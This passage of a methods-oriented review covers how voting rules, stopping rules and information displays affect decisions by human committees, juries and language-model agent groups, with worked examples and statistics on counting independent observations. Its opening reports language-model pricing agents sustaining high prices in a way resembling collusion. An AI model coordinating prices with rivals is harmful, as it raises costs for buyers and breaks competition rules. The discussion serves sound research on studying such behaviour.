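Simpler pricing programs have the same problem. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, found that programs that learn by trial and error sometimes settle on high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, give an example from a market where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. In theory, prices should end up close to cost, and with most pairs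 of learning programs they did. But two copies of UCB, a program that learns only from its own past profits, kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the maximum.

Language models in the same market gave different results depending on how the researchers connected them to it. Models that set a price every period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. These set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters, but a baseline measured with one set-up can't be used for another. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

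Telling models not to collude doesn't give a reliable baseline either. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), such an instruction pushed prices almost down to cost, below the level expected from independent sellers. In Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a warning in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but they stayed above that level. Using the first result as a baseline would make ordinary competition look like collusion, and using the second could hide some actual collusion.

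A better baseline would keep the model, the prompt and the trading rules and remove the chance to coordinate. For the market with five sellers, an experimenter could turn off messages, hide the other sellers' past prices and give each seller new rivals every round. No seller could then reward or punish another for its past prices. If the average price were still near $90, a cartel would not be necessary to explain the high prices in the original market.

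## Changing only the voting rules: experiments with people

A committee has no buyers or sellers, so experimenters give its members goals through private payoff charts, which show each member what they will earn from every decision the group could make. In the most common design, which Kormendi and Plott used with their students, the group chooses a point on a plane and each member has a favourite point. The point could represent how much to spend on each of two budget items.

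Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, used the formula

points = 1,000 × e^(−d/55),

where *d* is the distance between the committee's choice and the member's favourite point. A member whose favourite wins earns 1,000 points, worth $18. A member 47 units away earns 425 points, and one 131 units away earns 92, or about $1.66.

### The core on a plane

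The five favourite points below come from the same experiment, moved and rotated so that member A's point is at (0, 0). They show how a proposal can be in the core, meaning that no majority wants to replace it. Suppose the committee has chosen (0, 0) and somebody proposes (3, −3) instead.

| Member | Favourite point | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (3, −3) | Vote on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
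| A | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 4.2 | Against |
| B | (−4.3, −17.9) | 18.4 | 16.5 | For |
| C | (−14.6, 0) | 14.6 | 17.8 | Against |
| D | (10.9, 45.7) | 47.0 | 49.4 | Against |
| E | (131.0, 0) | 131.0 | 128.1 | For |

The proposal loses by three votes to two, and any other proposal would lose too. C and E lie on opposite sides of A, so a move that brings the choice closer to one of them takes it further from the other. The same is true of B and D, and any move makes A worse off. So no proposal can get more than two votes, which makes (0, 0) the core.

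This depends on an exact balance. If A's favourite point moves 15 units, to (14.0, −5.4), A is closer to (3, −3) than to (0, 0), so the same proposal wins by three votes to two. But for every point on the plane, including (3, −3), a majority would prefer some other point. The core is therefore empty, and some theorists expected a committee in this position to be highly unpredictable.

### Fiorina and Plott's committees

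The classic test is Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Groups of five people had to choose a point on a blackboard. Anyone could raise a hand and propose a change, and the group voted between the proposal and the current choice. This went on until a majority voted to adjourn.

Fiorina and Plott compared the results with the predictions of 16 models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. Some models assumed that members pursue their own interests, and others that they seek a result that is good for the whole group. In *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, Grofman and Godfrey (2014) count only 14 distinct models among the 16, with just eight different predictions, because several models pick the same point. The experiment could therefore reject more than half of the models, but it couldn't distinguish between models that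 made the same prediction.

The core predicted the outcomes best, and committees ended at or close to it, though the results differed considerably when payments were low. Surprisingly, when there was no core, the committees' choices still clustered close to where it had been before the favourite points changed. Dougherty and colleagues later found the same pattern. When a majority could end the voting, their groups finished an average of 7.7 units from the core if there was one, and 16.1 units from its old position if there wasn't.

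Fiorina and Plott had no theory for this, and Grofman and Godfrey think the search for one made almost no progress for over 25 years. In 2006 William Bianco and co-authors proposed the uncovered set. A proposal belongs to this set if it can beat every other proposal either directly or in two steps, by beating something that beats the other. They reanalysed nearly a dozen experiments and found 90% of the outcomes inside the set. But Grofman, Godfrey and a colleague explained 90% of the same outcomes with a different idea, that committees settle on points that few other points can beat. Neither theory describes the steps a committee takes to reach an outcome. The success rate also has to be judged against the size of the predicted area, because a prediction that covered the whole plane would always be right. Of the 24 groups without a core that Dougherty and colleagues studied, 15 ended inside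 the uncovered set, although one member had special powers in a third of the 24.

### Who can end the meeting

Those special powers were part of a rule-only treatment. Dougherty and colleagues kept Fiorina and Plott's favourite points and majority voting, and changed only the way the voting ended. They divided 245 students into 49 groups, whose members could communicate only through proposals and votes. These are the results for the groups with a core:

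| What ends the voting | Average distance from the core | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A majority votes to adjourn | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| A 15-minute clock runs out | 22.6 | 11.7 |
| Member E decides alone | 52.7 | 32.0 |

E's favourite point is 131 units from the core, further than anyone else's. When E alone can end the voting, a majority without E can pass a proposal but can't make it final. The only proposals that no majority including E wants to replace are those on the straight line from A to E. The groups ended an average of 8.4 units from that line, so the theory predicts the outcomes well once it accounts for the stopping rule. Describing both set-ups only as "majority rule" would leave the gap between 7.7 and 52.7 unexplained.

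The theory did worse after A's favourite point moved. It predicted that groups under E's control would then end exactly at E's favourite point, but they finished 108 units from it, compared with 80 before the move. One E kept a group voting for 98 rounds, but the members who used the power longest generally did no better. The averages are uncertain because there were only eight or nine groups for each combination of rule and favourite points, but the groups under E's control ended much further from the core's position with both sets of favourite points.

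Without one group, the average for the clock would be 4.4. In that group, E had the right to make the first proposal, waited until time was almost up and then proposed E's own favourite point. Accepting it would have earned A, B and C at least 32 more points each, worth about 58 cents. A and C voted against it anyway, as did D, and A later called the idea of letting E win "utterly repulsive". Theory predicted that every first proposer would wait like this and succeed. Only E tried it, and the proposal failed because the others' anger outweighed the extra 58 cents.

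### Committees that miss the core

McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, describe committees that often failed to choose the core even though one existed. (This is the 1979 working paper behind their article *Experiments on the Core* (1981).) In one game, five members had to pass or reject five bills, and each bill had a different payoff for each member. Two of the bills show what went wrong:

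| Member | Bill A passes | Bill B passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

In a committee of five, only members 1 and 3 want bill A and only members 2 and 4 want bill B, so both bills would fail if everyone voted for what they wanted. But members 1 and 2 can each gain 8 by trading votes, which passes both bills. This leaves the other three members worse off than if both had failed. They would vote to undo the deal, but the rules did not let a committee reopen a decision.

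Committees with these payoffs reached the core in only two of seven trials. Across all versions of the game, committees reached it in 19 of 42. McKelvey and Ordeshook then had committees choose from a list of complete packages of bills. With the same payoffs, all seven committees chose the core. Voting on packages prevents members from locking in one trade at a time, which probably explains most of the improvement. But the new version was also simpler, because it left out six of the 32 possible packages and gave each member a ranking of the rest.

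Packages did not always solve the problem. In another game, with 14 options, committees chose the core in 18 of 30 trials. Seven of the 12 failures ended at an option that only two others could beat. Moving from there to the core required the votes of three particular members, one of whom ranked the core ninth and so had little to gain. Committees chose the core 43% of the time when members could see each other's rankings and 75% when they couldn't. McKelvey and Ordeshook suggest that members who couldn't see the rankings had to ask about them, and so understood the game better. They admit that they worked out such explanations after seeing the data.

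Even when a committee starts near the core, it may not stay there. Sauermann took two sets of favourite points from Fiorina and Plott's experiment and had the same committees make many decisions with unchanged preferences. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reports that their choices moved away from the core over time, and that having no core made no noticeable difference. A committee's first decision is therefore weak evidence about its later ones. Smith's traders, by contrast, got closer to equilibrium as they repeated the same market. One possible reason for the difference is that the core can be very unequal. With the payoffs that Dougherty and colleagues used, A earns 1,000 points at the core and E earns 92. The other members may accept that inequality once but want to make up for it when it keeps happening.

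### Why a juror may vote against the evidence

The members of these committees want different things. Jurors all want the correct verdict but have different information, so voting rules affect how well they combine what they know.

Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of six jurors privately receives a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that is right 70% of the time. The signals' errors are independent whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, an assumption that would be doubtful for six copies of one language model. The jurors vote at the same time without talking, and a conviction requires all six votes. They consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad.

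A juror with an innocent signal thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. However, this juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other five all vote guilty, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If the others follow their signals, five guilty votes mean five guilty signals. Together with the juror's own innocent signal, they put the odds of guilt at

(7/3)⁵ × (3/7) = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

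a probability of about 97%. In the only case where the vote matters, the juror should therefore vote guilty.

If every juror always voted guilty, though, the votes would carry no information, and a juror would do better to follow the signal. The symmetric equilibrium, in which all jurors use the same strategy, lies between these extremes. Jurors with a guilty signal vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty with probability *s*. Any given juror then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3s if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7s if the defendant is innocent. In a jury of *n*, a juror with an innocent signal has no reason to prefer either vote when

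0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)ⁿ⁻¹.

Writing r = (7/3)^(1/(n−1)), the solution is

s = (0.7 − 0.3r) / (0.7r − 0.3),

which is about 0.31 for three jurors and 0.65 for six. The larger the jury, the more guilty votes a juror has to imagine, and the less the juror's own signal counts.

For six jurors, this gives the following verdicts:

| Rule and behaviour | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
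|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows their signal | 12% | 0.1% | 56% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 52% | 19% | 66% |
| Four votes needed, everyone follows their signal | 74% | 7% | 84% |

Strategic voting makes a unanimous jury more accurate, but still less accurate than one juror deciding alone, who would be right 70% of the time. It also leads to the theory's best-known prediction, which Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998: requiring unanimity can convict more innocent defendants than majority rule, even though most people think it protects the innocent. When each juror's signal is right 70% of the time, the theory predicts this for six jurors but not for three. With three jurors, it predicts that 14% of innocent defendants are convicted under unanimity and 22% when two votes are enough.

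### Juries in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this by varying jury size, the number of votes needed to convict, and whether jurors could take a straw poll first. Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022) review the results in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*. Under unanimity, jurors with an innocent signal voted guilty 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six; the theory predicted 31% and 65%. Many jurors therefore voted against their own evidence, and they did so more often in the larger jury, as predicted.

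Six-person juries under unanimity convicted only 3% of innocent defendants, compared with the predicted 19%, and convicted fewer of them than juries under majority rule did. Most of the gap from the prediction arises because jurors with innocent signals voted to convict 48% of the time, not the predicted 65%. At the predicted rate, a juror votes to convict an innocent defendant 76% of the time. At the observed rate, this falls to 64%. Because all six jurors have to agree, the chance of a false conviction is the sixth power of these numbers, so it falls from 19% to 7%. A theory that is roughly right about individual votes can therefore be badly wrong about the group's decision. Guarnaschelli and colleagues account for both the votes and the verdicts by assuming that people make mistakes, make costly ones less often, and expect others to make them too.

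Strategic voting nearly disappeared in an earlier experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, which used juries of 12 and a larger penalty for convicting the innocent. Under unanimity, jurors with an innocent signal voted guilty 19% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. Under majority rule, the figures were 15% and 39%. The number of wrong verdicts did not differ significantly between the rules, but the juries convicted only twice in 120 rounds, so this is weak evidence about how the rules compare. Jury size and the penalty both differed from the other experiments, so it is unclear which made jurors more cautious. Anderson and colleagues suggest that dislike of risk may have contributed.

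Keeping the same people together seems to matter less for juries than for Sauermann's committees. Nageeb Ali and co-authors compared standing juries with juries they reshuffled after every verdict and found no difference in voting. This may be because the jurors all wanted the correct verdict, so there was no losing member to compensate next time.

### Seeing other votes and talking first

Jurors could also vote one after another, in public. In theory, this need not change anything. The economists Dekel and Piccione showed that any symmetric equilibrium of simultaneous voting is also an equilibrium when jurors vote in turn, because a strategic juror already votes as if everyone else's vote made theirs decisive.

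Anderson and colleagues tested both orders under majority rule and unanimity, and the order made a clear difference. Jurors voted guilty more often when they voted in turn, and juries reached more correct verdicts because they acquitted fewer guilty defendants. The only false convictions also came from voting in turn, but they were extremely rare. The results suggest that people learn from votes they can see, but don't reliably work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. An equilibrium that assumes they do can therefore be a poor guide to a rule's effect.

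A straw poll gives jurors similar information before the vote that counts. In the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, about 90% of jurors revealed their true signal in the poll. When the poll was not tied, jurors voted with its majority 83% of the time.

Goeree and Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) tested how free discussion changes the effect of voting rules. It compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups whose members wanted the same thing and in groups whose interests conflicted. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different decisions, much as theory predicted. Discussion reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Members mostly told the truth about their private information, and their messages predicted the group's decision well.

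When members share a goal, this happens because discussion gives them the same evidence. Once six jurors have told each other their signals, they will usually favour the same verdict, so requiring six votes instead of four makes little difference. An experiment that compares voting rules only after free discussion may therefore find no effect from a rule that matters a great deal when people can't talk. Testing each rule with and without discussion would reveal the difference.

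Discussion also takes time, which matters in most committees but not in most experiments. Saral argues that when members have a reason to keep discussion short, a group will stop as soon as it has the votes it needs, so the differences between rules should return. A group that needs unanimity has to keep talking after a majority agrees, so it may hear more of the evidence.

Unanimity can have another advantage when members care about how they personally voted as well as about the group's decision. Under majority rule, a single vote often changes nothing, so members can vote as they personally prefer and rely on the others to make the right decision. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* shows that unanimity reduces this temptation and can make honest discussion easier. Unanimity may therefore be the best rule for committees that talk before voting, although it is the worst for juries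 that vote without discussion.

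## Voting rules in committees of language models

An experimenter can have the same language model vote under majority rule and then under unanimity, with the same payoffs and no memory of the earlier vote. Ali did this with GPT-4.1 in 18 bargaining games. Three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group, had to choose among eight plans. One representative, the proposer, made an opening offer, and the other two replied with counteroffers. The proposer then put one final offer to a vote. If it failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

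In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, and only one plan in each would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. Each game had two final votes under each rule. In one vote the proposer saw only which plans the others had named, and in the other it also saw their messages. Under majority rule 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left some group worse off. Under unanimity only two passed, and both benefited every group. In the other six games the groups' interests were aligned, and the best plan passed every time under both rules.

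This is about as close as research on language models has come to testing a change in the voting rule alone. The two votes in a game share the same counteroffers, so Ali counts each game as one independent observation. Over all 18 games, unanimity reduced the share of votes that left a group below its fallback. The reduction was 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 22.2 to 63.9.

### Recounting the old ballots

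A stricter threshold can block offers that would otherwise have passed, and it can also lead representatives to propose or vote differently. Recounting the old ballots under the new threshold separates these effects. The change in outcomes from the recount is the mechanical effect of the rule, and the rest of the change observed under the new threshold is the behavioural effect.

Ali recounted the majority-rule ballots with a threshold of three votes instead of two. All 15 deals would have failed, as would the nine offers that had already failed.

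| Offers and ballots | Yes votes needed | Deals that harm a group | Deals that benefit everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority games | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| From the majority games, recounted | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From the unanimity games | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Let N(m, k) be the number of deals that pass when an offer needs *k* yes votes, with m₂ for the offers and ballots from the majority games and m₃ for those from the unanimity games. Then

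N(m₃, 3) − N(m₂, 2) = [N(m₂, 3) − N(m₂, 2)] + [N(m₃, 3) − N(m₂, 3)]

2 − 15 = (0 − 15) + (2 − 0).

Unanimity protected the groups from harm but rarely led the model to propose a deal that helped all of them. Its mechanical effect was 15 fewer deals, and its behavioural effect was two more. A higher threshold cannot make a failed offer pass, so the two mutual gains had to come from different behaviour. There could have been 24 mutual gains, since every menu contained a plan that helped all three groups, but the proposers put that plan to a vote only twice and the other representatives never named it in their 24 counteroffers.

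The split between behavioural and mechanical effects depends on which ballots the experimenter recounts. Suppose two representatives voted yes on each of the 22 offers that failed under unanimity. All 24 offers would then pass with a two-vote threshold, so the behavioural effect would be nine more deals and the mechanical effect 22 fewer. If each of the 22 offers had only one yes vote, the behavioural effect would be 13 fewer deals and the mechanical effect zero. Ali reports only the recount of the majority ballots but has published the individual actions, so anyone can recount the unanimity ballots.

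### What the proposer can see

Ali then kept unanimity fixed and changed what the proposer saw. These games used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and only four plans. The representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan first made a public request, then the proposer made its single offer. One game had these payoffs:

| | P1 (requested) | P2 (offered) | P3 (fallback) | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
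| Proposer's payoff | 51 | 77 | 41 | 57 |
| Requesting party's payoff | 58 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Third party's payoff | 60 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Groups better off than the fallback | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The proposer offered P2, the requesting party voted no, and the proposer got 41 points. P4 would have given the proposer 57 points and left the others better off too.

In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the counts in the last row of the table. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 without the counts to 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). The voters never saw the counts. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it, so the whole improvement came from the proposer's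 offers.

In an earlier set of 60 games, the counts came with a reminder of the threshold, and agreements rose from 1 to 37. The two sets used different games, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the reminder.

Even 31 of 60 games is a modest result. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them in about 30 games. A proposer that always granted the request would have offered one in all 60.

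Displaying the counts made a large difference even though the voting threshold stayed the same. An experimenter who showed the counts only in the unanimity games, where they seem most useful, would wrongly attribute the display's effect to the unanimity rule. The experimenter therefore has to use the same display under both rules or treat it as part of the rules being tested.

An aid that helps proposers predict votes might have quite different effects under different voting thresholds. Ali used the histories of the GPT-4.1 games to ask for new final offers, with an aid that counted the groups that would gain, repeated the threshold and told the proposer to expect self-interested votes. Across both rules, the aid made proposers 31.9 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that paid them most among those with enough likely supporters. Such a plan has to help everyone under unanimity,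 but it can leave one group worse off under majority rule. Nobody voted on the new offers, so this is evidence only about proposals.

### What counts as a good result when interests conflict

Whether majority rule did badly in Ali's games depends on the benchmark. In the four-plan example, P2 gives the groups 181 points in total, compared with 169 for P1 and 154 for P4. It would also beat each of the other plans by two votes to one, which makes it the core under majority rule. An experimenter who measures total payoff or distance from the core would want P2 to pass. One who requires that nobody lose would prefer P1 or P4, and one who looks at the worst-off group would choose P1. When interests conflict, there is no correct answer to count, so experimenters have to state their benchmark in advance.

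In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) report both total utility and equality. Three GPT-4o mini agents divided 100 units of each of three goods, and each agent preferred a different good. Over ten rounds, they exchanged messages, made proposals and voted. The researchers ran this 100 times under each of six voting rules. After the last round, groups under unanimity had 48% of the largest possible total utility, compared with 80% under majority rule. Utilities were more equal under unanimity, where the lowest averaged 88% of the highest, compared with 64% under majority rule.

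That looks like a trade-off between wealth and fairness, but the utility function shows that the agents didn't face one. Each agent's utility was

u = (own favourite)^0.8 × (second good)^0.1 × (third good)^0.1.

Total utility is highest when each agent gets 80 units of its favourite good and 10 of each of the others. This gives every agent a utility of 52.8, so the division is also perfectly equal. Splitting every good equally among the three agents gives each a utility of 33.3, or 63% of the maximum, and would have beaten the unanimous groups on both measures without any discussion. Comparing the groups with this simple baseline shows how little their negotiation achieved, much as random traders provide a baseline for markets.

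The comparison between majority and unanimity has few confounds, because both used the same number of rounds and the same single-choice ballot. However, the agents knew which rule applied, and Cho and colleagues note that this knowledge alone can change agents' behaviour. That change is part of the behavioural effect, and recounting the majority ballots would help to separate it from the effect of the threshold. Three of the other rules also changed the ballot, using ratings, rankings or points instead of a single choice.

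### When the question has a right answer

The members of a committee that checks whether a computer program works share the goal of reaching the correct verdict, so the experimenter can compare their decision with the truth. Accuracy is a sufficient benchmark if every error is equally bad. Otherwise, the experimenter needs to weight each error by how bad it is.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use the loss

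(share of good cases rejected) + κ × (share of bad cases accepted).

Here κ is how common bad cases are relative to good ones, multiplied by how costly it is to accept a bad case relative to rejecting a good one. Suppose five voters each approve 80% of good cases and 25% of bad ones, and their errors are independent (an assumption that language models often violate). The best threshold then depends on κ:

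| Yes votes needed | Good cases accepted | Bad cases accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Majority rule is best when κ is 1, and requiring four votes is best when κ is 4. Unanimity is best only when κ exceeds about 28.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. They chose voting thresholds using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. A threshold chosen to suit the losses assigned to errors reduced this to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77.

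These effects are purely mechanical, because the models voted without knowing the threshold. Jury theory predicts that a voter who knows that conviction requires unanimity may vote against its own evidence. Testing this prediction with language models requires telling them the rule and collecting new votes.

### Voting and consensus in debates

Many systems have several agents discuss a question before they settle on an answer. *Voting or Consensus* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for choosing that answer, using three agents that had different expert personas but all ran on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Four were voting rules, and three were consensus rules, which ended the discussion once enough agents agreed with the current answer. Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks.

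Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, the thesis behind that paper, also gives results for the larger Llama 3 70B. The table shows the average score for voting minus the average for consensus, leaving out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision:

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −2.3 | +1.1 |
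| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| Difficult mathematics | −1.3 | −11.2 |

The murder mysteries account for two-thirds of the smaller model's advantage from voting on reasoning tasks. Kaesberg advises caution about this result because the small model had trouble following the prompt under consensus. The advantage disappears with the larger model. On mathematics, which the paper leaves out, consensus did better. Voting has a large advantage with both models only in reading comprehension, and with the smaller model that advantage comes from questions that the text answers. Consensus did better when the text contained no answer, so the average depends on the mix of questions.

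Kaesberg and colleagues' comparison of voting with consensus changes the length of the discussion, the computing budget and the way the group produces its answer, along with the decision rule. They write that they changed only the decision protocol, but agents in the voting groups had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, while consensus could end the discussion in the first. Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus 1.42. They estimate that voting took about 15 times as much computing time as a single agent reasoning step by step, and consensus about five times as much. Agents also wrote separate final answers before a vote, whereas under consensus the last agent wrote one answer for the group.

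Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes crediting a method with a gain only if the method it beat used at least as much computation. Consensus's small lead on knowledge tasks meets this standard because consensus used less computation than voting. Voting's lead on reading comprehension does not yet meet it. Extra discussion may not explain that lead, though, since accuracy on the multi-step questions tended to fall slightly when agents had to talk for longer before voting.

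*L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, found that consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters but lost to it for models with 8 billion. It attributes this to smaller models giving in too easily to a flawed answer. Like the murder-mystery results, this suggests that no ranking of decision rules will hold for models of every size.

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) avoided most of these problems by applying several rules to the same recorded debates. The instructions to the agents didn't mention a voting rule, so the rules could differ only in when they stopped the debate and which answer they selected. The researchers used Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model to test committees of three, five and seven agents on four sets of questions. In all 12 combinations, the accuracy of majority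 rule and unanimity differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and unanimity required between 20% and 97% more text.

"Unanimity" means different things in the two studies, so this result may not conflict with the enormous difference in Ali's games. In Ali's games, one no vote sends everyone to the fallback. In Bilgin and colleagues' debates, disagreement prolongs the discussion, and after five rounds the committee decides by majority rule, so nobody has a veto. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that papers in this field may also define consensus and majority voting differently from one another.

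Experiments can also vary whether agents discuss a question before voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with one taken after debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from its results that, over 14 combinations of model and test, a single agent averaged 67.0%, five agents that voted without debating averaged 74.7%, and five that debated for two rounds before voting averaged 71.5%. Debate therefore lowered the average relative to an immediate vote, though comparing it only with the single agent would suggest that it helps. Across nine published studies, multi-agent systems beat one answer from a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also generate several answers.

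Discussion helped human juries in Goeree and Yariv's experiment, but each juror had private evidence to share, and agents that all receive the same question do not. Exchanging messages can prompt agents to think more about the question, but using the same computing to generate more independent answers may work better.

### Seven governments and one vote

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turned seven historical governments into ways of organising agents. In the Tang China version, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision, and in the Athens version, seven citizens vote on proposals. The researchers tested all seven and a single agent with three models. On 23 short office tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangement ranged from 57 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. On 104 longer tasks, it was only 8 to 12 points.

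With MiniMax M2.5, the Tang China arrangement scored 88.2% and the single agent scored 31.1%, a gap of 57 points. The seven governments alone differed by up to 45 points. The best arrangement also changed with the model. Tang China scored only 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5, Tang China's reviewer kept rejecting plans, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps.

Fei and colleagues keep the model and underlying software fixed and call the governance specification the sole controlled variable. But each specification sets the personas, the number of agents (from one to ten), the stages of work and who reviews whom, so several things vary at once. These choices also change how much computing each task takes. On the short tasks with MiniMax M2.5, the single agent used about 9,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, Athens about 45,000 and the US federal system about 123,000.

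Only Athens votes, and it always uses majority rule, so the results can't be used to compare voting rules. Athens scored 68.4%, 12.9% and 57.9% on the short tasks with the three models, but its citizens also have different ideologies written into their prompts, so these scores don't isolate the effect of voting. The software already supports unanimity and weighted votes. Running Athens under each rule with the same seven citizens would properly test the rule's effect.

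### Electing a manager

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents elect a manager who can punish and reward the others. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.32 of each token it puts in. Every five rounds, the agents hear speeches, exchange private messages and vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes manager.

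Groups running on one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while groups that mixed models did so in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this low turnover to challengers splitting the opposition vote, so an incumbent with two votes beats three challengers with one each. The explanation is plausible and testable, but they never varied the voting rule. Recounting the ballots under another rule can't fully replace such a test, because a ballot with one name doesn't show whom the voter would support in a runoff.

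When all five agents run on the same model, a challenger may govern exactly as the incumbent does, so low turnover isn't necessarily a failure. A better benchmark than turnover would be how much the group earns under the elected manager compared with what it would earn under the best manager available.

The study also compares elected managers with permanent ones and with a role that rotates every round. Elections add speeches and campaign deals, so this comparison changes much more than how the group selects its manager. The reported effect of having a manager has a similar problem, because the groups without one couldn't send messages. Groups running on xAI's Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one. Grok 3 groups that had no manager but could send messages cooperated in 95% of decisions.

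Differences between so few groups are also hard to interpret. The researchers ran the condition without messages or a manager in two separate experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek V3 went from 64% to 97%. A gap that large between two voting rules could easily be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

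## Why copies of one model are not independent participants

Running more groups would show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash typically cooperates in Seyedin and colleagues' game, but not how other models behave. What we can conclude from a set of runs depends on which observations count as independent, and that is harder to decide for copies of a model than for people.

### How laboratories count people

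Recruiting from one pool and assigning people at random evens out differences in skill across groups, but people in the same group still influence one another. Frechette (2012) explains in *Session-effects in the laboratory* that observations from the same session may therefore be more alike than observations from different sessions, and that the standard statistical corrections are sometimes inadequate. In an example Healy gives students, ten sessions with 12 people and 20 periods each produce 2,400 decisions but far fewer independent observations.

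The simplest solution is to average the results within each session and compare the averages, which leaves ten observations. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level*, however, argues that the design of the experiment should determine the unit of analysis, and that analysing by session can produce false positives when people make repeated choices in the same environment. In a comparison of market rules, the design makes the group the right unit, because everyone in a market trades under the same rule and the group is the smallest unit that could have had a different one.

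### Two hundred markets, four models

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows how much information repeated observations contain. If each group supplies *n* observations, and any two from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent observations by the factor

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective number.

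Chupilkin's 200 markets ran for five periods each, producing 1,000 efficiency figures. If the correlation between periods of the same market were 0.6 (an illustrative value), the design effect would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 1,000 figures would carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The 50 figures for each combination of model and rule would carry about as much as 15 independent ones.

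The number of models is still four. If an experimenter tests M models in R independent markets each, the variance of the average over all of them is

(variance between models) / M + (variance between markets) / (M × R).

Running more markets shrinks only the second term. With a single model, the first term stays at its full size, and the experimenter cannot estimate it from the data.

Across Chupilkin's four models, the effect of moving from the call market to the double auction ranged from −64.8 to +17.6 percentage points. If the four models were a random sample of all models, the 95% interval for the average effect would run from −72 to +38 points. Running more markets per model would make the four estimates more precise but would barely narrow that interval.

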